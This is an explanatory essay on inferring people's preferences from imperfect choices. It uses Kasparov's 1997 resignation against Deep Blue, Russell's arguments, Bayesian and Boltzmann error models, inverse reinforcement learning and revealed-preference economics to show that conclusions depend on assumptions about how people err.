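# Inferring preferences from imperfect behaviour: the Kasparov chess example and models of human error

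## The Kasparov example and the terms it needs

Preference inference is the problem of working out what people want from what they do. Economists have long treated purchases as evidence of what buyers prefer, and since the late 1990s computer scientists have written algorithms that infer preferences from records of people's actions. Human error makes both kinds of inference harder, because a mistaken choice is poor evidence of the goal behind it unless the observer (the person or machine watching) has some idea of how the chooser goes wrong.

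Suppose a chess engine far stronger than Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s, has to infer what he wants from the moves he plays. He chooses a move that loses by force, although another move would have held the draw. If the engine assumes that he plays as well as it does, it must conclude that he knew the move lost and played it anyway. It would then infer that he wanted to lose, or at least did not mind. This is absurd to anyone who has seen him play. The engine evaluated the position correctly and its logic is sound, but its assumption about his skill is wrong.

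### Game 2, New York, May 1997

Kasparov once did something very close to this in public. He played a six-game rematch against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue from 3 to 11 May 1997 and lost 3½ to 2½ (Chess Programming Wiki, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*). He won the first game but resigned the second, playing Black, after the machine's 45th move. Some hours later it emerged that he could apparently have drawn. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, a newspaper column from that week, thought it was probably the first time Kasparov had resigned a drawn position.

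The mistake is understandable. Deep Blue had just moved its rook to a6, where it attacked Kasparov's queen. The natural reply is to exchange queens (45...Qxc6 46.dxc6), which leaves White with a pawn two squares from promotion. The Spectator (1997) explained that this is hopeless because White brings the bishop to e6 and the rook to a7, pushes the pawn, and wins at least a piece. The saving move was 45...Qe3, which abandons a bishop. White takes it (46.Qxd6) and Black answers with a quiet rook move, 46...Re8. Black's queen then either wins a bishop back or draws by checking the white king forever. If White tries 47.h4, the obvious capture loses and Black needs the pawn move 47...h5, whose point, in Hartston's account, appears only many moves later.

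Deep Blue missed the draw too. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, checked the machine's logs and found that it had predicted the queen exchange and evaluated its own position at more than a pawn and a half. After the game, its programmers entered 45...Qe3, and it recognised the draw after several minutes of computing. One of them, C.J. Tan, announced the result from the stage during game 3. One contributor to a computer-chess forum thread, *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, remembered several people spending all night with every computer they had to convince everyone else. In 2014, Silver gave the position to the engine Komodo 8, which had rated White about two pawns ahead a move earlier and cut that to 0.40 of a pawn within seconds. He added that such an engine would easily beat Deep Blue even on a smartphone, so ordinary consumers now have access to the kind of far-sighted observer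 the thought experiment describes.

The position was probably drawn, though the question has stayed open longer than most retellings suggest. In a 2017 forum thread, one poster reported that Kasparov now calls the position lost in his book *Deep Thinking*, and another insisted that he had shown a win for White in every line. An earlier analysis with the engine Rybka had also found a dangerous try for White, ending with a pawn move that attacks Black's rook and queen at once. But in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL posted a line from the stronger engine Stockfish 8 in which Black escapes with a queen check and the evaluation settles at 0.00, which means the position is equal. This line is good evidence for a draw but does not prove it.

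If White was winning all along, Kasparov's resignation was sound and there is no mistake to explain. If the position was drawn, he gave up half a point by resigning. The observer in the thought experiment therefore has to evaluate the position correctly before it can interpret his resignation correctly.

### Kasparov as the observer

The day before, in game 1, Kasparov had misread the machine instead. Deep Blue was the agent (the one whose actions need explaining). Near the end of a game it was about to lose, it blundered with a move that looked crazy by human standards. Boyd recounts in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, a 2015 radio script, that Kasparov spent the evening studying the move with his own chess computer. He took it for a sign of enormous depth and decided that Deep Blue had been trying to tempt him into a long, losing sequence.

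A more mundane explanation came out in 2012. Murray Campbell, one of the three IBM scientists who designed Deep Blue, told the statistician Nate Silver (no connection with the chess writer above) that the program had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. This was a bug, and the team fixed it between games. Finley (2012) reported the story for *Wired* when Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* appeared.

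Campbell is a good source for the fault because he helped to build the machine, but he is a single source speaking fifteen years later, and Boyd's retelling relies on the same book. The evidence for the fault's effect on Kasparov is weaker. The claim that Kasparov "had never considered that it was simply a bug" comes from Campbell, and Boyd concedes that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play.

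Accounts also mix up the games. Finley places the move at the end of the first game or the beginning of the second, depending on who is telling the story, and says a grandmaster praised it as a refined defensive move. Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, links the same praise to game 2, in which Deep Blue tightened its control of the position instead of taking pawns (36.axb5 and 37.Be4). Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused IBM of cheating. Neither a bug nor a hidden grandmaster is needed to explain those moves, since the leading engines of 2015 also chose 36.axb5.

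The engine in the thought experiment overestimates Kasparov's skill and therefore wrongly infers that he wanted to lose. Kasparov made the same mistake when he overestimated Deep Blue's skill and inferred a trap that did not exist. His accusation of cheating came from the opposite mistake, since he thought the machine was incapable of a move that it could find.

### Where the example comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is largely responsible for popularising the argument in AI research, and his first version of it concerns Go. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) discusses the match that the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could detect this. Russell writes that it would be reasonable to infer that Lee wanted to win but that limits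 on his computing power kept him from always finding the right move. It would be wrong for AlphaGo to infer that he preferred losing. To learn his preferences, a machine therefore has to understand something about the thinking that produced the move.

The chess example comes from a later essay, *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), which imagines two people playing, one of whom loses because of a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that watched and assumed perfect rationality "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose". Russell doesn't name the loser. Using Kasparov connects the argument to the events of 1997, but this is best taken as an illustration, since no engine is on record as having drawn this conclusion about him.

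Russell has his own Kasparov example, and it is the mirror image. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he offered what he called a straw man, in which Kasparov wanted to lose every game he ever played but made decisions so backwards that he kept choosing the best move. His delight after a win would also be backwards, a failed attempt to look unhappy. Nothing in his visible behaviour rules this out. Russell traced the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wrote about "radical interpretation", the task of making sense of a speaker or agent from scratch.

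He replied that such a reading makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned whenever he had an obvious checkmate in one move, nobody could sensibly maintain that he wanted to win. Russell proposed an assumption of "minimal rationality", which holds that people will generally make the obvious choice when there is one. If someone is offered a lump of coal or a thousand dollars and takes the money, an observer can infer that they prefer the money. The observer can then work from easy cases like this towards the hard ones.

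Game 2 shows how this would work in practice. The saving line began with a bishop sacrifice and took a roomful of computers a night to find. Because the move was far from obvious, an observer who assumes only minimal rationality can't infer from the resignation that Kasparov wanted to lose. The games in which he did deliver an easy win are better evidence of what he wanted. It is harder to say whether the assumption of minimal rationality comes from observation or has to be brought in from outside. Russell and the researcher Stuart Armstrong disagreed slightly about this, although Russell put the difference down to emphasis.

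Tom Griffiths, who studies human and machine cognition at Princeton, described the same situation with a much wider gap in ability. In *Humans*, a talk for the online magazine *Edge*, Griffiths (2019) imagined a superintelligent system that regards the people around it as "cute little pets" and would like to respect their wishes. These people do not compute the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (whose locations are the subject of a famous open problem in mathematics), and they have not found a cure for cancer, but the system should not infer that they have no interest in either. Griffiths argued that to avoid this mistake, the system must be able to simulate what an agent with much tighter limits should be doing. He compared this to being the parent of a toddler, who acts in very strange ways for reasons that make sense once you understand how toddlers think.

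### The terms

A *reward function* formally represents an agent's preferences by assigning each situation and action a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The simplest one for a chess player depends only on the result, giving 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Real players also care about prize money, reputation and sleep, and a fuller reward function would include those.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in every situation. Kasparov's policy would cover every legal position, including millions he never faced. The game score of 4 May 1997 records a few dozen of the policy's choices, the last of which was to resign.

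Between the two stands the *planner*, which is whatever turns the agent's reward function into a policy, with all its errors and limits included. Written as an equation,

π = p(R),

where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. Kasparov's planner took in his memory for patterns, the few lines he could calculate before his clock ran down, and his opinion of what a computer would and would not overlook. Someone who explains a policy by naming both a planner and a reward function has put forward a *planner-reward pair*.

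Human planning involves more than slow calculation. Russell lists short-sightedness, weakness of will and emotion, but gives most weight to the way people act within layers of earlier commitments. Someone typing a sentence is choosing the next word, not considering whether to burn the house down for the insurance. Similarly, a chess player who has settled on passive defence may look only at defensive moves and never consider a queen sortie that abandons a bishop. Russell also points out that people use their own planners to guess at how others plan, by asking what they would want if they acted that way. A chess engine can easily run another engine, but it has no human mind with which to simulate a person.

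The observer sees part of π and wants to know R. It cannot see p directly, so it assumes an *error model*, which describes how the agent's choices depart from the best ones for his goals. The engine that concluded that Kasparov wanted to lose used the simplest error model, in which he makes no errors. A more sensible model might assume that he judges lines correctly up to a certain number of moves ahead and misjudges lines that depend on something later. Under that model, a man who badly wants to win can still resign in a drawn position. The next example uses a small position and actual numbers to show how a single move can support such different conclusions about what he wants.

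*Bounded rationality*, a phrase that goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means choosing with limited time, memory, knowledge and computing power. Everyone's rationality is severely bounded. Russell imagines a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in the world, listing every possible sequence of English words. After a year it would have reached only sequences of eleven words, whereas a human life contains about twenty trillion choices of how to move one's muscles. Kasparov's match against Deep Blue is a less extreme example. Griffiths says Kasparov examined perhaps three moves a second, using as much energy as a light bulb, while Deep Blue examined something like 100,000. Other accounts put Deep Blue's speed far higher.

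Simon deliberately left the phrase vague. Griffiths and his colleagues try to sharpen it with what they call resource rationality. On this view the rational agent uses the algorithm that does best once thinking time has been paid for, which can be written as

choose the algorithm *a* that maximises E[U(*a*)] − C(*a*),

where E[U(*a*)] is the expected value of the action that the algorithm leads to and C(*a*) is the cost of running it. A player with two minutes left who trusts a rule of thumb and goes wrong may have made the best use of two minutes. For an observer this is welcome, because it suggests that some errors can be predicted from the limits that produce them. It won't cover everything. A member of Griffiths's audience asked about people who know that sugar is bad for them and eat it anyway, and he agreed that not all poor choices come from limited calculation.

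*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of algorithms that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with rewards and punishments and finds behaviour that earns a high score. Russell proposed the idea in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

The match shows how such a method fails with a bad error model. By Hartston's tally, after three games Kasparov had won one, lost one that he should have drawn, and drawn one that he should have won. Suppose the observer assumes that Kasparov plays perfectly and that his reward depends only on the result. In game 1 he won when he could have resigned at any moment, so the observer infers that he values a win at least as highly as a loss. In game 2 he lost when he could have drawn, so he must value a loss at least as highly as a draw. In game 3 he drew when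 he could have won, so he must value a draw at least as highly as a win. All three can hold only if he values a win, a draw and a loss equally. With more games, the observer has gone from concluding that Kasparov wanted to lose to concluding that he is indifferent to the result, which is also wrong.

### Why not simply copy him?

An assistant could avoid this problem by learning Kasparov's policy directly instead of inferring what he wants. Given enough of his games, it would predict his moves and play them. This works well for many purposes and needs no error model.

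But a faithful copy of Kasparov would repeat his mistakes, including his resignation in the final position of game 2. An assistant that knew he wanted the best result he could get, and that could calculate further than he could, would play 45...Qe3 and draw. Similarly, in Griffiths's example, a system that imitated people perfectly would fail to cure cancer just as they have. A machine that is more capable than the people it serves can use its extra abilities only if it knows what those people are trying to do.

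Copying has one advantage, which is that a copy of Kasparov loses only the games he would have lost. If an assistant watched game 2, assumed he was playing perfectly and concluded that he wanted to lose, it would use all its extra strength to lose for him, even from positions he would have won on his own.

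## Why one move can support opposite conclusions

An engine that thinks Kasparov wanted to lose and a spectator who thinks he blundered have both seen the same move. They disagree because they make different assumptions about his skill. The argument that an observer can't avoid such assumptions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An action is evidence for a goal only in so far as the goal makes the action likely.
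2. How likely the goal makes the action depends on how the agent turns goals into actions.
3. So an observer with no error model can learn nothing about the goal from the action.

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence comes in. For a reward function R and an observed action a, it reads

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) × P(R).

Here P(R) is the *prior*, the probability the observer assigned to R before seeing the action. P(a | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with reward function R would take action a. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the product for every candidate reward function, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. With only two candidates, odds are simpler. The odds after the action equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Because only the ratio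 matters, an action can be very unlikely under one goal and still be evidence for it, as long as the action is even less likely under the other goal.

The second premise concerns the likelihood, P(a | R), which has no value until the observer assumes something about the planner p, because the same wants lead to different behaviour under different planners. This holds for IRL in general (AIhub, *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023). Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call such an assumption a forward model. It predicts what people will do from their goals and beliefs, and an inverse model uses it to infer those goals and beliefs from what they did.

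One of the most widely used forward models is the Boltzmann rule, which Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, trace to work that Luce published in 1959:

P(a | R) ∝ exp(β × value of a).

An action's value is how good it is by the agent's own reward function, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β grows, the agent picks the best action more reliably, and an action worth *d* less than the best one is exp(β*d*) times less likely. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) infers goals by combining this rule with a prior over goals, and defines an action's value as minus the cost of reaching the goal that way. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies the same two formulas to animated characters, revising the probability of each goal after each of a character's actions.

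### Three moves, two goals

Suppose a chess player has three moves to choose from. Move A gives up a bishop for an attack that wins the game much later. Move B wins a knight at once but allows a forced loss several moves later. Move C gives away the queen immediately.

| Move | True chance of winning | Chance as it looks to a player who searches only a few moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 |
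| B | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To simplify the arithmetic, this example excludes draws, so the chance of losing is 1 minus the chance of winning. The player either wants to win and values a move by its chance of winning, or wants to lose and values it by its chance of losing. The observer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the player wants to win, then sees him play B.

Take first an observer that knows the true chances, assumes that the player knows them too, and uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 20. If he wants to win, the three moves get these weights:

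- A: exp(20 × 0.90) = exp(18) = 65,659,969
- B: exp(20 × 0.10) = exp(2) = 7.39
- C: exp(20 × 0.05) = exp(1) = 2.72

The probability of B is its share of the total, 7.39 / 65,659,979, or about 0.000000113. A player who wants to win would choose it about once in 8.9 million tries. If he wants to lose, the values are 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, and the weights change:

- A: exp(2) = 7.39
- B: exp(18) = 65,659,969
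- C: exp(19) = 178,482,301

B's share is now 65,659,969 / 244,142,278, or 0.269. Dividing this by 0.000000113 (using the unrounded figures) gives about 2.39 million, so a player who wants to lose is about 2.39 million times more likely to choose B than one who wants to win. The prior odds were 99 to 1 that the player wants to win, so the observer divides 2.39 million by 99 and gets odds of about 24,000 to 1 that the player wants to lose.

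Now take an observer that has the same prior, the same β and the same rule, but assumes that the player sees only a few moves ahead. It still knows the true chances. It simply doesn't credit the player with that knowledge, and applies the rule to the chances in the right-hand column. For a player who wants to win:

- A: exp(20 × 0.60) = exp(12) = 162,755
- B: exp(20 × 0.85) = exp(17) = 24,154,953
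- C: exp(20 × 0.05) = exp(1) = 2.72

B's share is 24,154,953 / 24,317,710, or 0.993. He sees a free knight and takes it. For a player who wants to lose, the apparent values are 0.40, 0.15 and 0.95:

- A: exp(8) = 2,981
- B: exp(3) = 20.1
- C: exp(19) = 178,482,301

B's share is 20.1 / 178,485,302, again about 0.000000113. Someone trying to lose would be very unlikely to take a knight that seemed to put him well ahead when he could give away his queen instead. Someone who wants to win is therefore about 8.8 million times more likely to play B than someone who wants to lose. Combined with the prior, this makes the odds that the player wants to win roughly 870 million to 1.

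The two observers agree about the position, the prior and the mathematics of choice, and differ only over whose evaluation goes into the formula. Jacob and colleagues criticise the ordinary Boltzmann model more generally for making the probability of an action depend only on its true value, and not on how hard that value is to work out. In the table, A is the best move and also the hardest to appreciate, but a formula that includes only its value of 0.90 can't account for that difficulty.

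Some goal-inference programs do put the agent's own estimates into the rule. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models the agent as a planner with limited computation, instead of making the usual assumption that it acts optimally or with Boltzmann noise. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to the estimated cost of reaching a goal.

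The figures 0.60 and 0.85 are assumed. To get them, a real observer would need a theory of how chess players search, and the answer depends heavily on that theory being roughly right. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell writes that "we are mostly in the dark at present" about how humans actually make decisions.

### An observer that allows no errors

The Boltzmann rule gives every move at least a tiny probability, but an observer that assumes perfect play rules some moves out. A perfect player who wants to win always plays A, and one who wants to lose always plays C, so B has probability zero under both goals. If the player does play B, the odds become 99 × 0 to 1 × 0, which is undefined, and Bayes' rule gives no answer.

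This looks different from the original example, in which an engine that assumed perfect play concluded that Kasparov wanted to lose. A player who wants to lose can do no better than resign or make a move that loses by force. B is a bad move but not the worst one available, so it doesn't suit either goal perfectly.

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a maze. In one layout, an agent walks to a blue star. In another, where it could reach either the blue star or an orange one, it chooses the orange one. When the orange star becomes harder to find, the agent goes to the blue one again. No reward function makes all three routes optimal, but an agent that can look only a limited distance ahead would take all three.

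As β rises, the Boltzmann observer becomes more certain of the wrong answer, until it reaches this deadlock at the limit and has no answer. Both likelihoods shrink, but the one for winning shrinks far faster. With β = 40 instead of 20, B is about 9 trillion times likelier from a player who wants to lose than from one who wants to win. Having no answer is the safer failure, because an observer that sees a move it considered impossible has good reason to doubt its error model, whereas odds of 24,000 to 1 look like evidence about the player.

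### A stronger prior, or a longer record

The obvious reply is that hardly anyone plays chess in order to lose, and an observer that knew this would start with much longer odds than 99 to 1. Russell observes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that when two people play, usually one of them loses, "but not on purpose".

To finish at even odds after seeing B, the observer that uses true values would have to start at 2.39 million to 1 that the player wants to win. To finish at 99 to 1, its original starting odds, it would have to start at about 237 million to 1. A prior that strong would keep the observer from wrongly concluding that a player wants to lose, but it would also make the observer nearly unable to recognise a player who does. If such a player gave away his queen with C, the same observer would still think it 13 to 1 that he was trying to win. The strong prior also leaves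 the faulty likelihood in place for the next move.

Lowering β is a more reasonable repair, and it shows how much the 24,000 to 1 odds depended on setting β to 20. With β = 20, a player who wants to win misses A only about once in 6.5 million tries, and no real player is that reliable. With β = 5, he finds A about 97 per cent of the time. B is then only about 24 times likelier from someone who wants to lose, and the observer still puts the odds that he wants to win at 4 to 1. So an observer that expects ordinary mistakes avoids the absurd conclusion here. But its odds have still fallen from 99 to 1, when the evidence should have made it slightly more confident that he wants to win. Any β above zero has this effect, because by the true values B is always a better move for losing than for winning.

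The player's record gives the observer more evidence. Suppose the observer with β = 20 had earlier watched him choose A in a similar position. A player who wants to win almost always chooses A, while one who wants to lose would choose it about once in 33 million tries. The good move therefore outweighs the later blunder, and combined with the prior, the two moves give odds of about 1,400 to 1 that he wants to win. A grandmaster's record contains thousands of good moves, so it would seem to settle whether he wants to win.

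A record of earlier games helps only if the observer assumes that Kasparov wanted the same thing every time. Players have sometimes taken money to lose a particular game, and an observer that allows for this can't simply add up evidence from different days. The earlier games then only set the prior for today's, which brings back the problem with strong priors. The record also helps only if the blunders in it follow no pattern. A player who regularly underrates quiet sacrifices will play B whenever a position like this comes up. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated suboptimal actions mislead an observer that expects only random noise.

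### Reading preferences off without probabilities

Preferences can also be inferred from choices without Bayes' rule. Economists had a method that uses no likelihoods long before the first IRL algorithm, and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, adapts it to infer the objective of an adversary's radar.

In the economic version, a shopper with a fixed budget buys a basket of goods x₁ at one set of prices q₁, a basket x₂ at prices q₂, and so on. If the shopper bought x₁ when x₂ cost no more, x₁ must be at least as good for the shopper as x₂. Afriat's theorem gives the exact condition under which all the purchases fit some utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function). They fit one if and only if there are numbers φₖ, and positive numbers λₖ, such that for every pair of purchases s and k

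φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ qₖ·(xₛ − xₖ).

Here φₖ plays the part of the utility of basket k, and qₖ·(xₛ − xₖ) is how much more basket s would have cost at the prices of purchase k. An equivalent condition rules out cycles, in which the purchases rank x₁ above x₂, x₂ above x₃ and x₃ strictly above x₁. When the condition holds, the observer can construct a utility function directly from the numbers:

U(x) = the smallest, over all k, of φₖ + λₖ qₖ·(x − xₖ).

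Usually, many sets of numbers satisfy the inequalities, and any increasing transformation of U fits the purchases equally well. The result is therefore a set of utility functions, with no probabilities assigned to them.

This result is consistent with the argument. The observer learns something about the shopper's wants without estimating P(a | R), but the method still assumes an error model, one that allows no errors. The theorem defines a utility maximiser as someone who always makes the best purchase they can afford. A utility function stays in the set if it makes every choice optimal and is removed otherwise, which amounts to giving each choice a likelihood of either one or zero. Applied to move B, the method rules out both the wish to win and the wish to lose.

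The observer still couldn't rule out complete indifference, because every move is optimal for a player who doesn't care about the outcome. Krishnamurthy excludes this possibility by assuming that more of any good is always better. This is a mild assumption for groceries, but the chess equivalent would be that the player always prefers a higher chance of winning, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

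Armstrong and Mindermann describe a variant from 2006 that allows for mistakes. It relaxes the optimality condition and looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour has low *regret*, meaning that it falls only slightly short of the best possible. By the true values, B falls short of the best move for winning by 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, but of the best move for losing by only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the method would infer a wish to lose. By the values the player sees, B is the best move for winning and falls short of the best move for losing by 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, so the method would infer a wish to win. The conclusion flips as it did under Bayes' rule, even though this calculation uses no probabilities. The second premise therefore does not depend on the Boltzmann formula or any other particular way of scoring choices.

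People can rely on an error model without writing it down, and experiments suggest that they do. Nobody watching Kasparov resign had to compute a likelihood to know that he would rather have won, but that is weak evidence against the argument. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants compared pairs of choices and judged which gave stronger evidence of a preference. A model that inferred preferences from choices predicted their judgements, and a further experiment found that participants did not expect the people they were judging to be perfect maximisers. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) found that people could still infer an agent's goals when it blundered. Models that allowed for only one kind of mistake, in actions or in whole plans, did badly when the agent made the other kind.

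### Being unsure about the errors

The conclusion of the argument still needs some care. It would be easy to read it as requiring the observer to know how the player errs, and that is too strong. An observer can be unsure between several error models and weight them, as Armstrong and Mindermann do when they write the likelihood of a policy as a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

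Suppose the observer gives equal weight to the two error models above, the one in which the player knows the true chances and the one in which he searches only a few moves ahead. If he wants to win, B has a probability of about ½ × 0.993, nearly all of it from the shallow search. If he wants to lose, the probability is about ½ × 0.269, nearly all of it from the true values. The ratio is 3.7, so this single move raises the odds that he wants to win from 99 to 1 to about 370 to 1. From the same starting odds, even an observer who is 99 per cent sure that the player knows the true chances ends at about 3.7 to 1 in favour of winning. The remaining 1 per cent is enough to keep the observer from concluding that he wants to lose, because a player who wants to win is far more likely to choose B if he searches only a few moves ahead than if he knows the true chances. Giving the shallow search a 1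 per cent chance is a much weaker assumption than a prior of 237 million to 1 in favour of winning.

The observer still has to supply the weights P(p), and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the sum is undefined without them. Equal weights don't help either. Suppose the observer gives the same weight to a normal player, who pursues his goal, and to Russell's backwards player, who wants one result but chooses as if he wanted the opposite. A backwards player who wants to win chooses exactly as a normal player who wants to lose does, and vice versa. B then has the same probability under both goals, so the ratio is 1. The odds stay at 99 to 1 whatever move he makes, and the observer learns nothing about his goal from it.

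Economists found a related result for quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players of a game usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest payoff. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any normal form game (one that lists each player's options and payoffs in a table), even under strong restrictions on the unobserved part of the players' choices. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the model without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the noise has the Boltzmann form with a given β. This rules out some behaviour, but the three-move example shows that it can also rule out the true explanation.

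All these calculations assume that the player wants either to win or to lose. If the player could have other goals, a move that an engine rates poorly may not be an error. *Gambits* (2021) reports that players who offer a gambit go, on average, from 0.14 points ahead to 0.93 behind, and interprets this as a preference for lopsided gambles.

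## What separates a mistake from an unusual preference

A player who sacrifices a pawn for a wild position may have misjudged the sacrifice, or he may enjoy wild positions enough to accept worse chances of winning. He has made a mistake only in the first case. A *mistake* is a choice that is worse than another available option by the agent's own reward function. In the three-move example, B is a serious mistake for a player who wants to win and a very small one for a player who wants to lose. Options are judged by their prospects before the outcome is known, so a sensible gamble that fails is not a mistake.

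The definition works for anyone who already knows the goals. An observer still trying to infer them faces a circular problem, because it needs to know the goals to identify the mistakes, and it must identify the mistakes before it can infer the goals from the other choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker example. Alice has a full house, and only one possible hand would beat it, but her opponent Bob has been playing as if he holds that hand. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and expect to lose because she trusts his confidence. If Bob turns out to have a weak hand, her call was a good decision in the first case and a misjudgement in the second.

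### Taking choices at face value

One way to avoid this circularity is to do without the idea of a mistake. The economist Paul Samuelson did this in a 1948 paper on *revealed preference*, the approach used in the earlier shopper example. It ranks options by what people choose, without reference to their state of mind.

The best defence of this approach is compatible with people making mistakes. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a reading on which choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect anything deeper. The approach also restrains observers, who could otherwise call a choice a mistake, credit the person with whatever goals they find sensible, and overrule the choice in the name of the person's "true" wishes.

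Assuming that people choose rationally is also useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers used drivers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then predicted the effect of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut pollution. Past behaviour would not have supported that prediction without a model of what drivers wanted.

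Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a good enough approximation. But they object that someone can fail at an achievable goal without wanting to fail, as Kasparov did when he resigned game 2.

Kasparov probably thought he was choosing between resigning a lost game and playing on, not between a draw and a loss. If so, his resignation was rational. A defender of the view that choices reveal preferences could point this out, but would then have to concede that choices alone are not enough, because the observer also needs to know what Kasparov believed about the position. Steinhardt and Evans, who work on machine learning, give the everyday example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk.

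### Four tests and five cases

If some choices are mistakes, the observer needs a way to identify them without already knowing the agent's goals. It could ask whether the agent would have chosen differently with correct information, with more time, on reflection, or in a setting without a feature known to distort choices. The table applies these tests to five cases.

| Case | Correct information | More time | Reflection | No distorting feature |
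|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov resigns a drawn game | Mistake | Mistake, given enough hours | Mistake | Unclear |
| A parent lets a child win | Not a mistake | Not a mistake | Not a mistake | Mistake, if the child's presence is a distortion |
| A player takes money to lose | Not a mistake | Not a mistake | Mistake, if he is later ashamed | Mistake, if the money is a distortion |
| A player prefers a beautiful risk to a safe win | Not a mistake, if he knows the odds | Unclear | Depends on when he is asked | Mistake, if the audience is a distortion |
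| A smoker says she wants to stop | Not a mistake, if she knows the dangers | Not a mistake | Mistake | Mistake, if the craving is a distortion |

The information test works well on the chess cases. Kasparov would presumably have played 45...Qe3 if someone had shown him why it draws, whereas the parent would keep losing even if someone pointed out winning moves.

Two players can make the same risky move for different reasons. Suppose a safe move wins 95 per cent of the time and a sacrifice wins 70 per cent. A player who values an ordinary win at 1 and a beautiful one at *v* prefers the sacrifice if 0.70*v* > 0.95, or *v* is above about 1.36. Another player values all wins equally but thinks the sacrifice works 97 per cent of the time. Both sacrifice, but only the second would switch to the safe move if he learned the true odds.

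If a mistake is a choice that someone would have made differently with more information, it is hard to decide what counts as information. Kasparov could see the whole position, so information has to include consequences he hadn't worked out. But if it includes everything that will happen, every failed gamble becomes a mistake, because the player would have chosen differently had he known the result. The test also fails to count it as a mistake when someone has read the warnings about smoking and still smokes.

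If a mistake is a choice people would change given more time, we have to decide how much time to allow. The draw in game 2 was so hard to find that Kasparov might have missed it even with another ten minutes. With a generous allowance, a hurried move would count as a mistake even if it was a sensible use of the time left. More time may not help at all with the smoker, who has already had years to think.

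Reflection seems closest to what people mean by someone's own goals, and it agrees with the smoker's view of herself. But reflective judgements shift. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other research they cite found that changing the order of questions altered how people assessed their own values.

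Bernheim and Rangel raise a further problem. Suppose the smoker decides on Monday not to smoke on Friday, then lights a cigarette on Friday evening. An observer might ask her beforehand which decision should count, but her answer, like Monday's decision, would be made in advance. It can't settle whether deciding in advance improves her judgement or makes her underrate a pleasure that she appreciates only in the moment. The observer could then ask which of her answers to trust, but that question would raise the same problem, as would every question after it.

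Looking for features of a situation that distort behaviour doesn't reliably separate mistakes from preferences. A parent who deliberately loses to a child would play to win against someone else, just as a smoker might not smoke if nobody had left a packet on the table. Almost everyone would deny that affection for a child is a distortion, because they already have a view about what the parent wants. An observer without such a view couldn't tell which features were distortions. The test also doesn't clearly identify Kasparov's mistake, since he might have missed such a difficult line in a quiet room against a human opponent.

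### Bernheim and Rangel: discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel keep the respect for choice but drop the assumption that a person's choices all agree. They describe each decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may sway the choice but shouldn't matter to someone judging the result, such as which option carries the label "status quo". They then define a ranking, written P*:

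x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

If the person sometimes takes x over y and sometimes y over x, neither ranks above the other.

The ranking P* is never circular, however erratic the choices. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. Someone offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available. But people do choose something, so such a circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking finer than P* must sometimes overrule a choice.

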